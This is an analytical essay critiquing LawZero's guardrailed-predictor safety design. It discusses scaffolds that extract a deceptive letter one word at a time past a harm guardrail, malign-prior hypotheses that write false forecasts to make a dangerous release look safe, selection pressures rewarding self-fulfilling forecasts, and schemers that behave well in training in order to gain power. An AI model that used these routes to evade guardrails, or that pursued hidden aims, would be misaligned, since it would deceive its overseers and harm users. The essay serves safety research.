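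A network may learn some things that can't be put into words. Suppose it recognizes failing banks from a pattern in the timing of thousands of payments, and no statement describes the pattern. It might use the pattern to give a 0.6 probability that a bank will miss a payment next month, while giving only 0.1 that the bank is in financial trouble. Training would penalize that combination, since a missed payment nearly always means trouble, so the pattern would eventually affect the network's answer about financial trouble too. What the network learned could stay hidden only if no question used in training depended on it.

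Bengio and colleagues' definition of caution covers only the predictor's answers, so a predictor with hidden knowledge of this kind can still meet it. They therefore rely on the guardrail to withhold when an answer about harm is uncertain.

### Asking what an agent would write

Contextualization separates questions about the world from questions about what people say, but users can still ask the second kind. For example, the correct answer to "What would a skilled swindler write to this depositor?" is a manipulative letter.

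Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could predict text as well as a language model, because anyone could rebuild a next-word predictor from it by asking, for each possible next word, how probable it is that the text continues with that word. In practice, a program could halve the list of candidates each time by asking for the probability that the next word is in the first half, then picking a half at random with that probability. With 65,536 possible words, this takes 16 questions per word, or 4,800 for a 300-word letter. If the program were writing a swindler's letter, the result would still be written to deceive, even though every answer was an honest probability.

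Contextualization alone would not stop the letter. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the program would include the text so far in each new question. Checking one word at a time wouldn't help much, because a single word hardly changes the risk of fraud. A well-designed scaffold could have the guardrail judge the whole letter, but the protection would then come from the scaffold and the accuracy of its harm estimates.

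Designers can't simply forbid questions about what agents would do. A guardrail that checks an untrusted AI agent has to predict accurately what the agent will try next, and perhaps what a capable attacker would do with a program the agent has written. Designers therefore have to control who receives the answers and whether any program acts on them.

### Agents inside the best explanation

Aims could also enter through the hypotheses that a predictor uses to explain its data, even if the data contain no purposeful text. LawZero's prior favors short descriptions, and its extreme version is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the universal prior covers every program that outputs a string of symbols and gives shorter programs more weight. Each additional bit in a program halves its weight. A predictor using this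 prior forecasts the next symbol by taking a weighted average of the next outputs of all programs that have reproduced the data so far.

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that many of the programs with the most weight could contain agents who would use them to influence us. A very short program can specify a universe with simple laws. Xu gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules and form complex patterns. If such a universe runs long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it.

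The beings might discover that a short program could produce their physics, and suspect that someone in another universe is using that program to make predictions. To influence that universe, they would work out which parts of their own universe such a program is likely to read out as its predictions, and write there the data that an important predictor elsewhere is trying to forecast. If what they wrote happened to match that predictor's data so far, their program would keep its weight while less accurate ones dropped out. Then, when a forecast mattered, they would write something false that served their interests.

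The true explanation of what a particular camera recorded has to describe the laws of physics and also say where in the universe the camera is. Christiano thinks this takes enough bits that a stranger explanation could be shorter and be chosen over the true one. The table compares the two explanations using invented numbers.

| Part of the explanation | Ordinary world (bits) | Beings who write the data (bits) |
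|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 100 | 100 |
| Where to read the data | 300 | 50 |
| The beings decide to try (1 chance in 1,000) | – | 10 |
| They pick this camera among those worth influencing | – | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 360 |

The beings' explanation is 40 bits shorter here, so it would have about a trillion times as much weight. It is shorter because the beings consider only cameras whose data affect important decisions, while the ordinary explanation has to specify this camera's location among all possible places.

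Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after the deceiving demon that Descartes imagined. They reply that a predictor could save the same bits without the beings, by using the hypothesis that the data come from a random important and exploitable place. With the numbers in the table, this hypothesis would take 200 bits plus the length of a definition of "important and exploitable". If the definition took fewer than 160 bits, the hypothesis would be shorter than the one with the beings, and it would contain nobody who could insert a false forecast. Cohen and Hutter think the direct definition is much simpler, because the beings would need to be both intelligent and willing to devote resources to an enormous project whose success they could never verify.

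Cohen and Christiano had argued about this in 2021 in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen's main objection was that the beings couldn't know which of their actions affected the program's output. He gave the example of a simple computer with 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ possible sets of instructions, more than 10³⁸, and the beings couldn't work out from anything they observed which set was the real one.

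Christiano answered that they wouldn't need to know. They could ignore the rules they couldn't influence and try to influence many others at once, for example by building gigantic structures or controlling the most energetic events in their universe. He conceded that only a tiny fraction of all output rules would read data from such places, but he expected an even smaller fraction to read from one random camera on Earth.

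They also disagreed about how the beings would make decisions. Christiano said the beings could limit the resources they use by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which adds about 7 bits to the explanation. Cohen objected that sensible agents don't decide at random whether to make a large effort. If the explanation needs a few extra bits at every step to make the beings behave as required, their intelligence contributes little to explaining the output, and specifying the output directly might be simpler. Christiano replied that the beings could also use other strategies, and the best one should do at least as well as choosing at random.

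Neither Christiano nor Cohen and Hutter could measure the quantities they were arguing about. Cohen and Hutter's point about the direct definition is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on guessing what an alien civilization would do. But they haven't shown that the definition is short, and Christiano's beings would have billions of years to work out which places are important.

Other critics doubt that the beings could understand the predictor. In a discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptic objected that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are very common, since algorithms that solve the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency, but agreed that the beings would have to predict more efficiently than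 the predictor running them. This makes the danger hard to imagine in a neural network of limited size, which would have to contain something equivalent to a scientific civilization. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI systems that people will actually build.

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason, which he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He thought that if the universal prior is a good way of reasoning and leads to the conclusion that simulators may interfere with its data, we should believe this too, and it makes little sense to call it an attack. He has since changed his mind somewhat. Cohen and Hutter also apply the argument to our own beliefs, but they treat the result as a reason to reject it. They argue that if the beings were the simplest explanation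 of an AI's data, we ought to conclude that something like Descartes' demon had been feeding us our experiences.

### When the hypothesis writes the forecast

In response to malicious hypotheses, LawZero argues that an honest predictor would also forecast the harm the agent would cause, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. Bengio and colleagues add that people could detect a dominant hypothesis of this kind by asking the predictor how it explains the data.

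The reply works well for an agent inside the world the predictor is describing. If the evidence suggests that a fraudster wrote a bank's accounts, the predictor will expect depositors to lose money. Christiano's beings are a harder case because, under that hypothesis, they write the forecasts themselves, including any forecast of harm, so they could make a dangerous release look safe.

Suppose the true risk of harm is 0.001 if the system stays silent and 0.9 if it releases a certain answer. For the release, the ordinary hypothesis correctly gives 0.9, but the beings' hypothesis gives 0.001. If the beings' hypothesis had 1% of the weight, the predictor would estimate the risk of release at about 0.89, and the guardrail would withhold the answer. Even if it had 99% of the weight, the estimate would be about 0.01. That is 2.3 higher in log-odds than the risk of staying silent, so a guardrail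 that allows an increase of at most 1 would still block the release. The guardrail would let the answer through only if the beings' hypothesis had more than about 99.8% of the weight.

The guardrail therefore protects users as long as the ordinary explanation keeps even a small share of the weight. But if the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, an explanation only ten bits shorter than its rival gets 99.9% of the weight. We couldn't detect the danger with the safety theorem either, because Bengio and colleagues use the same posterior to calculate the risk of harm.

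## Can consequences still reach the training?

LawZero's ban on consequence signals applies to a single training run, but a developer whose predictor proves useful will soon train a new one. By then, the first predictor's forecasts will have affected events, and people will have formed opinions about how good it is. Those effects and opinions can shape the new predictor, even if no run ever rewards a forecast for its effects.

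### What carries over between runs

Bengio and colleagues deliberately let a predictor's consequences reach later training in one way. Once people have used the predictor, its developers may add the events that followed to the record, in the same form as any other observation, and train a new predictor on the larger record. If a newspaper printed a forecast of 0.97 and depositors then emptied the bank, the developers would add both facts. Leaving such cases out would be unwise, because they are the best evidence of how people treat a forecaster they trust.

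The new observations also carry the effects of earlier forecasts. In the example of the thousand towns, a predictor that always announces 0.97 produces a record full of bank runs, while one that always announces 0.2 produces a record with few. A new network that learned only how often such banks have runs would repeat the earlier forecast. LawZero's predictor can avoid this because its record can include the forecast that each town read, and it answers a separate question about each forecast that might be released. But if every town read 0.97, the new observations contain no evidence of what a low forecast would have done.

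Bengio and colleagues note that training doesn't reward a predictor for manipulating the data that developers will collect later, because its own training run uses only a fixed set of existing data. But training data can still become lopsided without that incentive.

Consequences can also reach training through people's choices. Developers may keep the model that seemed most accurate in use. They may also reuse the settings that produced it, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Customers and funders may give their money to whoever has the best public track record.

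In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues rule out any loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". Their formal requirement is narrower because it applies only within one training process. If developers chose this year's learning rate because last year's model did well with customers, that choice would not violate the formal requirement.

### Two generations of a bank forecaster

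Suppose developers train two networks, A and B, which have the same loss on the closed record. They test each network in 500 towns, publishing its plain answer to whether there will be a run. A gives a probability of 0.2 in every town, and 100 towns have runs. B gives 0.97 in every town, and 485 have runs. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's average Brier loss is 0.16 and B's is 0.029. The developers conclude that B is the better forecaster and build the next generation on it.

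The developers could easily reach this conclusion from very little data. If each network forecasts for only one town, B scores better whenever its town has a run, which happens 97% of the time. If one network in ten favoured the higher forecast and the developers kept the best scorer after testing each on a single town, they would keep that network 97% of the time. This can happen even though nobody wants bank runs, and it doesn't require either network to want anything.

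LawZero's rules treat the developers' possible uses of these results quite differently.

| Use of the live results | Status under LawZero's rules |
|---|---|
| Adjust the network's weights in the same run | Forbidden |
| Choose among saved versions of one network | Forbidden |
| Choose between A and B, trained separately | Forbidden in the introduction, but the formal requirement names only saved versions |
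| Reuse B's settings in the next run | Not mentioned |
| Add the outcomes to the next record | Allowed |
| Win customers and funding with B's score | Outside the rules |

There is also a loophole in testing, because Bengio and colleagues let developers choose between saved versions of a network using measurements on the fixed record. Once the 1,000 outcomes have entered the next record, they are fixed data too. Developers who scored each network on the towns it had served would find B ahead again, and could describe the comparison as a test on historical data.

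Scoring both networks on the same towns would be fairer. There were 585 runs across all 1,000 towns, and A and B tie with an average loss of 0.391. But they tie only because each served half the towns. If B had served 800 and A only 200, there would have been 816 runs, and the losses would be 0.53 for A and 0.17 for B. The more widely used forecaster does better because its own forecasts influenced more of the outcomes in the record. The developers could remove this advantage by telling both networks which forecast each town had read. A network that accurately modeled how depositors react would then predict 0.97 for the towns that read 0.97 and 0.2 for the others, regardless of which forecast it would have announced itself.

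LawZero's design makes that kind of question standard. If A and B both answered it correctly, the scaffold would choose between 0.2 and 0.97, and A and B would no longer differ in what they released. But people could still select among scaffolds. A company whose scaffold released the more predictable forecast would have a better public record than one whose scaffold released the safer forecast. Bengio and colleagues require each scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria, but they can't control how customers choose between scaffolds.

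### Selection from outside the learner

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed experimentally that selection of this kind can change what a learner does. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, even though exploiting it would improve the learner's score. They tested whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive without changing how the learner was scored.

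In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best forecast for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an expected squared error of 2 per step. If it instead keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the first number, it adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but has no error on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

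Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned this strategy, because gradient descent reduces the error on the current step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the learners often learned to give up accuracy on one number to make the other predictable. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more common.

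The same pattern appeared in a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. Always defecting earns −0.5 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. The learners were supposed to maximize only the current reward. They defected without population-based training but often cooperated when it was added.

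This happened even when selection used only one step's score. Krueger and colleagues explain it with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it immediately earns 0.5, and population-based training replaces another learner with a copy of it. But a learner that keeps defecting earns −0.5 from its next step on, less than the cooperators' 0, so training soon replaces both defectors. Selecting on a single score can reward foresight because the score partly depends on what the learner did earlier. Selecting forecasters on their accuracy at one moment could also reward foresight if their past forecasts had already changed the people they were forecasting.

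Selection wasn't always necessary. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although Krueger and colleagues had set it to ignore future rewards. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were higher. Its value estimates treated this correlation as an effect of the current move. The failure required a special starting state and an artificial memory of a poor reward for defecting, and without them the learner always defected. LawZero's distinction between observing a forecast and causing it is meant to prevent this kind of error.

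### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy after every step, so that the next learner got the benefit of its sacrifice. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

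The remedy, context swapping, failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made a user more interested in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders in each trial to predict clicks and, in half the experiment, replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. This selection raised accuracy faster, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones trained without it, while below 60% they had changed it less. Context swapping made no significant difference to these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think the copies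 of the site had become too different for one recommender to suit them all.

Context swapping would not help with the bank run either. It removes the benefit of making *later* events predictable, but a forecast of 0.97 changes the event that the developers score it on, so B would get its better score before moving to another town.

These experiments support LawZero's ban on choosing models by live results, and they show why banning such signals inside each learner isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about LawZero's predictor because the learners were tiny and population-based training copied their weights, which Krueger and colleagues say gives selection more control than adjusting only the settings. LawZero plans to train each predictor from random weights, so B's successor would inherit its settings and a record full of runs, but not the weights that made B choose 0.97. That protection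 would disappear if LawZero adapted an existing model instead, which would be cheaper.

### Forecasters that learn from outcomes

Several groups now train language models to forecast by rewarding predictions that match what happened. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model wrote competing lines of reasoning about questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The researchers ranked these by how well their predictions matched the outcomes and trained the model to prefer the better ones. All 9,800 training questions had resolved by mid-December 2024. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic historical questions. Its best system, which combined seven training runs, reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions and made a profit of $52 in simulated Polymarket trading.

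None of these forecasts could have affected the outcomes, since the events were already over. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model also searches for its own evidence, and three layers of filtering keep out anything from after a cutoff date. Its reward for each answer is one minus the Brier loss. The filters are meant to stop the model from looking up the result, and the reward gives it no reason to influence the event. Bengio and colleagues' ban would allow the reward in all three projects, because the outcomes do not result from releasing the models' answers.

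In a live system, the consequences of forecasts come closer to reaching the training. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily cycle in which a model answers questions at 8 p.m. about events expected to resolve the next day. At 8:30 the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and uses them to update the model. It collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps around 500. Successive rounds of training improved the accuracy and calibration of all three models.

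So far this loop gives a forecaster very little scope to influence its reward. One sample question is about the highest temperature in Dallas, and the system stores the forecasts until the outcomes are known and doesn't publish them. But if a newspaper printed the forecasts each evening, the same software would reward the model on events that its answers had affected. The filters wouldn't prevent this, since Han and colleagues deliberately keep questions about outcomes that matter. Bengio and colleagues say that training a predictor on such live feedback takes it outside the setting they analysed.

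Whether the rewards would then favour predictable outcomes depends on which answers the training compares. Han and colleagues mention an earlier forecaster trained with group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Suppose the model gives several answers about one bank, and a newspaper prints one of them. All the answers share the same outcome. If the newspaper prints 0.97, an answer of 0.97 earns on average 0.59 more than an answer of 0.2. If it prints 0.2, an answer of 0.2 earns on average 0.59 more. The predictability of the outcome raises or lowers every answer's reward equally, so it favours neither forecast, but training will tend to strengthen whichever one the newspaper prints more often.

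The advantage returns if training compares answers given in different towns, where each town reads only its own answer. An answer of 0.97 then scores 0.971 on average, and an answer of 0.2 scores only 0.84. The advantage also returns if the developers use within-question comparisons every day but, after a month, keep the model with the best live score. That choice would bring back the incentive that the daily training avoids, much as population-based training did for Krueger and colleagues' learners.

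Training can keep outcomes out of the reward by scoring the forecaster's work instead. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses another language model to judge each segment of that work against a rubric. The judge sees only the segment and the beliefs carried into it. The forecaster can't get a higher reward by changing the event, but it may get one by tailoring its work to the judge. Han and colleagues criticize rubric rewards for leaving a gap between what training rewards and what people want from a forecast. Using live outcomes to close that gap would let the forecaster's effect on events influence its reward, which LawZero wants to prevent.

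A forecast's consequences could also reach the training through markets. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) discusses market-based rewards alongside rewards from outcomes. If training rewarded a model for matching a later market price, and traders followed the model's published forecasts, those forecasts could help produce the price used to score it.

### How much selection can do

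Human selection has little effect when forecasts have only a little influence. In the earlier film example, the best-scoring exaggeration lowers the expected Brier loss by only about 0.0011, which is much smaller than the chance variation. Developers comparing an honest forecaster with an exaggerating one, on separate films, would need about 61,000 films for each before the expected gap was twice the standard error, so in practice they would never notice the difference. The bank run is more dangerous because a single town is usually enough to reveal the difference between the forecasters.

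Selection can also find only behaviours of limited complexity. Keeping the best of ten networks can make any given property at most ten times as likely, which is 3.3 bits on Bengio's scale. Even if each generation inherited everything from the last, ten such choices would add at most 33 bits, compared with 664 for the game of Go. If a plan to escape human oversight is as rare as Bengio and colleagues believe, a few choices by developers won't produce it. But a preference for the more predictable of two correct forecasts might need only three or four bits, which one choice could supply.

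Automated selection is more worrying because it can continue for thousands of rounds. Population-based training can roughly double the share of a successful trait in each round, which adds one bit. It could accumulate 664 bits in 664 rounds if each step towards the behaviour improved the score. LawZero wants to withhold that signal of progress, but an automatic tuning program with access to live results would supply it even if every individual run obeyed the rules.

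### An experiment and an audit

An experiment with simulated towns could distinguish between the views. Researchers would train small predictors over perhaps twenty generations, let each generation's forecasts affect depositors, and track how often the predictors chose the more predictable of two correct forecasts. They would vary how they selected the next generation and what went into its record.

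If the researchers chose successors only by their performance on a closed record from towns that had never seen a forecast, Bengio and colleagues would expect no drift towards predictable outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues' analysis gives no reason to expect drift either, unless the predictors had learned to choose forecasts for the scores they would earn. Consistent drift would therefore be evidence that accurate predictors acquire aims of their own. If the researchers instead chose successors by live scores and changed nothing else, both LawZero and its critics should expect drift. Comparing successors that inherited weights with successors that inherited only settings would be informative, because LawZero's design depends on how much a fresh start removes.

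A third version would add the outcomes to the record, along with messages that earlier forecasters wrote to frighten depositors. If a network picks up aims from the agents it predicts, one trained to continue text should copy the frightening style, while one trained on contextualized data should report who wrote the messages and still give the right probability for each possible release.

The researchers should make calm more predictable than panic in half of the simulations. This would distinguish predictors selected for their scores from any that prefer bank runs.

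An auditor of a real developer would have to look beyond the training code. For every decision between runs, including the choice of settings, the auditor could ask whether the numbers behind it would have been different if the system had published different forecasts. If so, the developer could either compare models on the same events and tell each model what the public had read, or use only forecasts that stayed sealed until the event was over. Sealed forecasts would also help with customers and funders, since rules about training can't bind them. Han and colleagues describe live public benchmarks that already rank models on unresolved questions, and the benchmarks' organizers could keep every forecast secret until the answer is known.

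## Are predictors with aims rare among accurate ones?

Choosing between models a few times adds only a few dozen bits of selection, so it could produce a dangerous predictor only if such predictors were already fairly common. Bengio and colleagues think they are extremely rare, because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. How rare they are depends largely on whether those errors have separate causes.

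### One cause for many errors

In the chatbot example, the share of predictors that wrongly pass all 10,000 harmful replies ranges from 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, if the errors are independent, to 1%, if they all have the same cause. For a real network, the share is probably somewhere in between.

To see how fast the figure changes, suppose each reply has a score, and the guardrail misjudges the reply when its score is in the top 1%. Each score has a part shared by all the replies and a part specific to that reply, both following a bell curve. The larger the shared part, the higher the correlation between the scores of any two replies.

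| Correlation between two replies | Share of predictors that pass all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 0.1 | about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| 0.5 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

A correlation of only 0.1 removes more than 19,900 of the 20,000 zeros. The result is still tiny, but at a correlation of 0.9 it is large enough that a developer who trains many models should worry about it.

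This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which doesn't assume independence, but it weakens the reason for thinking dangerous predictors are so rare. In Bengio and colleagues' finer bound, m is the number of independent errors that the harm requires. If a single feature inside the network lowers every harm estimate at once, m is 1, no matter how many replies the guardrail has to let through.

Bengio's estimate for Go has the same weakness, because a player who has learned to read the board uses that one skill to find all hundred good moves. A hidden aim could be a similar common cause, and so could an innocent misunderstanding, such as believing that warm and reassuring replies are always harmless.

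### Whether the loss would reveal a common error

A feature that lowers every harm estimate makes the predictor less accurate, so training should tend to remove it. The strength of that tendency depends on how much weight harm questions carry in the training objective. Suppose the right estimate is 0.2 and the feature lowers it to 0.05. The expected logarithmic loss on that question rises by about 0.14. The overall loss then rises by 0.0000014 if harm questions carry a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, and by 0.014 if they carry a tenth.

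Bengio and colleagues therefore require the objective to give a "non-negligible weight" to safety questions, including every question the guardrail might ask about the effects of a release. They leave the exact figure to the designers. With enough weight, gradient descent should correct the faulty feature behind many mistakes more easily than it would correct 10,000 unrelated ones, because every harm question pushes that feature in the same direction.

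How heavily the objective penalizes a fault also affects how common that fault is among networks with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along flat directions, which hardly affect the loss. Equally good networks can differ widely in such a direction, so large errors of that kind are common among them. If the objective penalizes the harmful errors heavily, dangerous predictors are rarer than Bengio and colleagues estimate.

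Suppose the size of the common shift follows a bell curve among the networks in a band, and a network is dangerous if its shift is at least one standard deviation in the harmful direction. About one network in six is then dangerous. If the developers multiply the weight of harm questions by 100, and these questions account for nearly all the loss from the shift, the typical shift shrinks to a tenth of its size. A network must now be at least ten standard deviations out to be dangerous, and fewer than one in 10²³ is. The extra weight gives LawZero a better defence than the number of errors does, because it works even when all the errors have one cause.

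The defence is weaker against a fault that appears only in certain conversations. Suppose the feature lowers harm estimates only for affectionate replies to lonely users, and questions about these replies make up one in 10,000 harm questions. Even if harm questions carry a tenth of the total weight, the overall loss again rises by only 0.0000014. Yet the fault could affect all 10,000 replies that the chatbot needs to get past the guardrail.

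Bengio and colleagues also rely on incoherent answers to detect a predictor that understates harm. This check would catch a network that had only learned an odd meaning for the word "harm". But a network that mistook isolation for healthy independence might also predict fewer breakdowns and hospital admissions, in which case its answers would be consistent with one another. The record could correct this mistake only if it included what later happened to people like these users.

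Bengio and colleagues also address the worry that the meaning of harm might drift systematically. They reply that such a drift would have to be rare within its loss band, but that is the assumption in dispute.

### What the number of questions contributes

Bengio and colleagues also expect predictors with aims to be extremely rare because the number of questions a predictor can answer, d, is so much larger than the number that matter to the harm, m. They expect the main terms opposing safety in their finer bound to grow no faster than m, so the term in favour of safety, dΨ, should easily outweigh them.

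However, this advantage disappears in the one case they work out in detail, where a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. The m harmful answers then hold m/d of the squared error on average. Suppose a predictor is dangerous when they hold k times that average. If d is much larger than m, the dangerous share is at most about

exp(−(m/2)(k − 1 − ln k)).

The result no longer depends on the number of questions, because Ψ shrinks as fast as d grows. For m = 1,000 and k = 10, the full calculation gives an exponent of −3,567 with 100,000 questions, −3,369 with a million and −3,349 with a billion. Even the uncorrected formula leads to an exponent, (m/2)(k ln k − k + 1), that doesn't grow with d.

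One could object that the danger threshold need not be a fixed multiple of the average share. If the harm always took 1% of the total squared error, k would rise with d, and so would the exponent. But Bengio and colleagues define the loss as an average over questions. If the average squared error in a band is ε, and each harmful answer has to be off by e, the harmful answers hold me²/(dε) of the total. Dividing by m/d gives

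k = e²/ε,

which doesn't depend on d. If a harmful answer has to be wrong by 0.3 and the average squared error is 0.009, k is 10 whether the predictor can answer a million questions or a trillion.

Both sides of the comparison therefore grow with m, and the outcome depends on their relative sizes. When k is 10, each independent error adds about 3.3 to the exponent in favour of safety. Nobody has estimated how much the opposing terms subtract per error, so it doesn't follow from the geometry that dangerous predictors are astronomically rare.

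If training cuts the average squared error to 0.0009, k rises to 100 and each independent error contributes about 47. In this idealized case, rarity increases with accuracy and with the number of independent errors. But if training improves the answers to everyday questions and leaves the harm estimates as poor as before, the average loss falls while the harmful errors remain just as common.

The calculation also assumes that a shift moving all the harm estimates together is no more likely than any other pattern of errors of the same size. In a real network the same weights produce all the answers, so some of these shifts should be much more likely. If one feature controls all the harm estimates, we should set m to 1. The chance that the error's squared size is at least ten times its average is then about 1 in 640, compared with less than e⁻³³⁰⁰ for a thousand independent errors.

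### Counting for danger and counting for safety

Other researchers have counted possible networks and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to do this, whereas the goals developers want are quite specific. If many more goals lead to scheming than not, training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith trusts a loose version of this argument more than an exact count. He estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce scheming in goal-directed systems capable of it.

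Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalize. Of all the functions that fit a set of training examples, only a tiny minority also give the right answers on new examples, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. They said the mistake is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when a network's design and training make some far more likely than others. They put the probability that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

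An experiment on small image classifiers illustrates their point. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how accurately a network classifies new images if it is picked at random from all those that classify 600 training images correctly. With ten categories, guessing would get 10% of new images right. The typical network picked this way got between 66% and 77%. The probability of guessing 7,500 out of 10,000 images correctly is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The estimate from guessing is so far off because a network that can distinguish 7s from 1s gets hundreds of images right at once.

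The same scrutiny weakens the case for safety. A network that has learned to mistake manipulation for kindness will get hundreds of harm estimates wrong at once. We learn little about such a network by multiplying the probabilities of separate errors, just as we learn little about the image classifiers by treating their answers as guesses.

LawZero's theorem itself holds up better than Carlsmith's argument because it uses the actual random starting weights and so doesn't treat all predictors as equally likely. But Bengio and colleagues use an ordinary counting argument to claim that the dangerous share is small, since they appeal to the many harmless ways a network can go wrong.

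Carlsmith and LawZero reach opposite conclusions partly because LawZero counts patterns of answers, while Carlsmith counts goals. A harmful pattern requires thousands of specific answers, but a system that can plan works out the answers its goal requires. On Bengio's scale, 10,000 independent errors, each with a 1% probability, amount to about 66,000 bits. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to give an accurate predictor a harmful aim, but it might take far fewer if the predictor already contains most of what a planner needs. The aim would then be a much more likely source of the errors than coincidence.

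Simplicity matters for the same reason. Pakman and colleagues review evidence that random networks tend to compute simple functions, and that a function becomes roughly exponentially less common as its description gets longer. Lowering every harm estimate takes only a short description, while lowering exactly those that would let a particular escape plan through takes a long one, unless the network contains something that can work out which estimates those are. The targeted error is therefore probably rare in a network without a planner, but this argument doesn't show that uniformly lowered estimates are rare.

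### Does gradient descent pick at random?

We can learn about trained networks by counting random ones only if training selects among equally good networks more or less at random. C_bad is the limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share. It could be 1 if training selected these networks in proportion to how common they are at random initialization.

The evidence suggests that this is roughly right for some purposes. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that gradient descent finds with those that randomly sampling the weights would produce, given the same training data. The probability that gradient descent found a function depended mainly on how likely that function was under random sampling. Smaller differences between the two methods depended on settings such as the learning rate.

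Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call it "likely false" that training real networks amounts to exact Bayesian sampling. They endorse a weaker version, in which training samples fairly between separate regions of low loss but not within each region. Gradient descent corrects errors in steep directions exponentially faster than in flat ones. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, a weight's distance from its best value shrinks by a factor of e^(−ht), where h is the steepness and t is the training time. After ten units of time, a weight with a steepness of 1 has less than 0.005% of its original error left, while one with a steepness of 0.001 has 99%. A harmful tendency in a flat direction would therefore stay close to its random starting value.

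Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the probability that random starting weights would reproduce the behaviour of a trained language model with 31 million weights. They got about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, though their method may well underestimate such probabilities. Ordinary training still produced this model, which is why LawZero compares dangerous predictors only with equally accurate ones.

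They made such a comparison in another experiment, and the result favours LawZero. They trained one image classifier normally and another with an added reward for failing on a separate set of images. Both did well on the training images. By the end of training, the sabotaged network belonged to a smaller region of similar networks than the normal one, so it was the rarer of the two, though it had been the more common one until about 30,000 steps. This suggests that selective failure takes extra complexity. But the failures covered an arbitrary set of images, and a fault with a simple common cause might not need that extra complexity.

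The experiments by Pakman and colleagues are less reassuring about C_bad. With only 30 training images, networks trained by small-batch gradient descent were 17 to 27 percentage points more accurate on new images than typical random networks that fitted the training images perfectly. Gradient descent therefore favoured, by a wide margin, networks with a property that the training score didn't measure, namely accuracy on new images.

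This property was a welcome one, but the result shows that training isn't necessarily neutral about a property it doesn't reward. The gap narrowed to between 7 and 12 points with 600 images, though not at every step, so training may come closer to random sampling as the data increase. The networks were far simpler than a large language model, with at most about 152,000 weights, each restricted to two values.

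The amount of data also affects which networks are common. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the networks that training finds on a small dataset are probably the most common of those that fit it, even though networks trained on more data generalize better. If so, a measurement of how rare dangerous predictors are among networks that fit one dataset may not hold for a larger one.

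### When narrow training changes everything

The most suggestive evidence that many errors can share a cause comes from language models given further training on a narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

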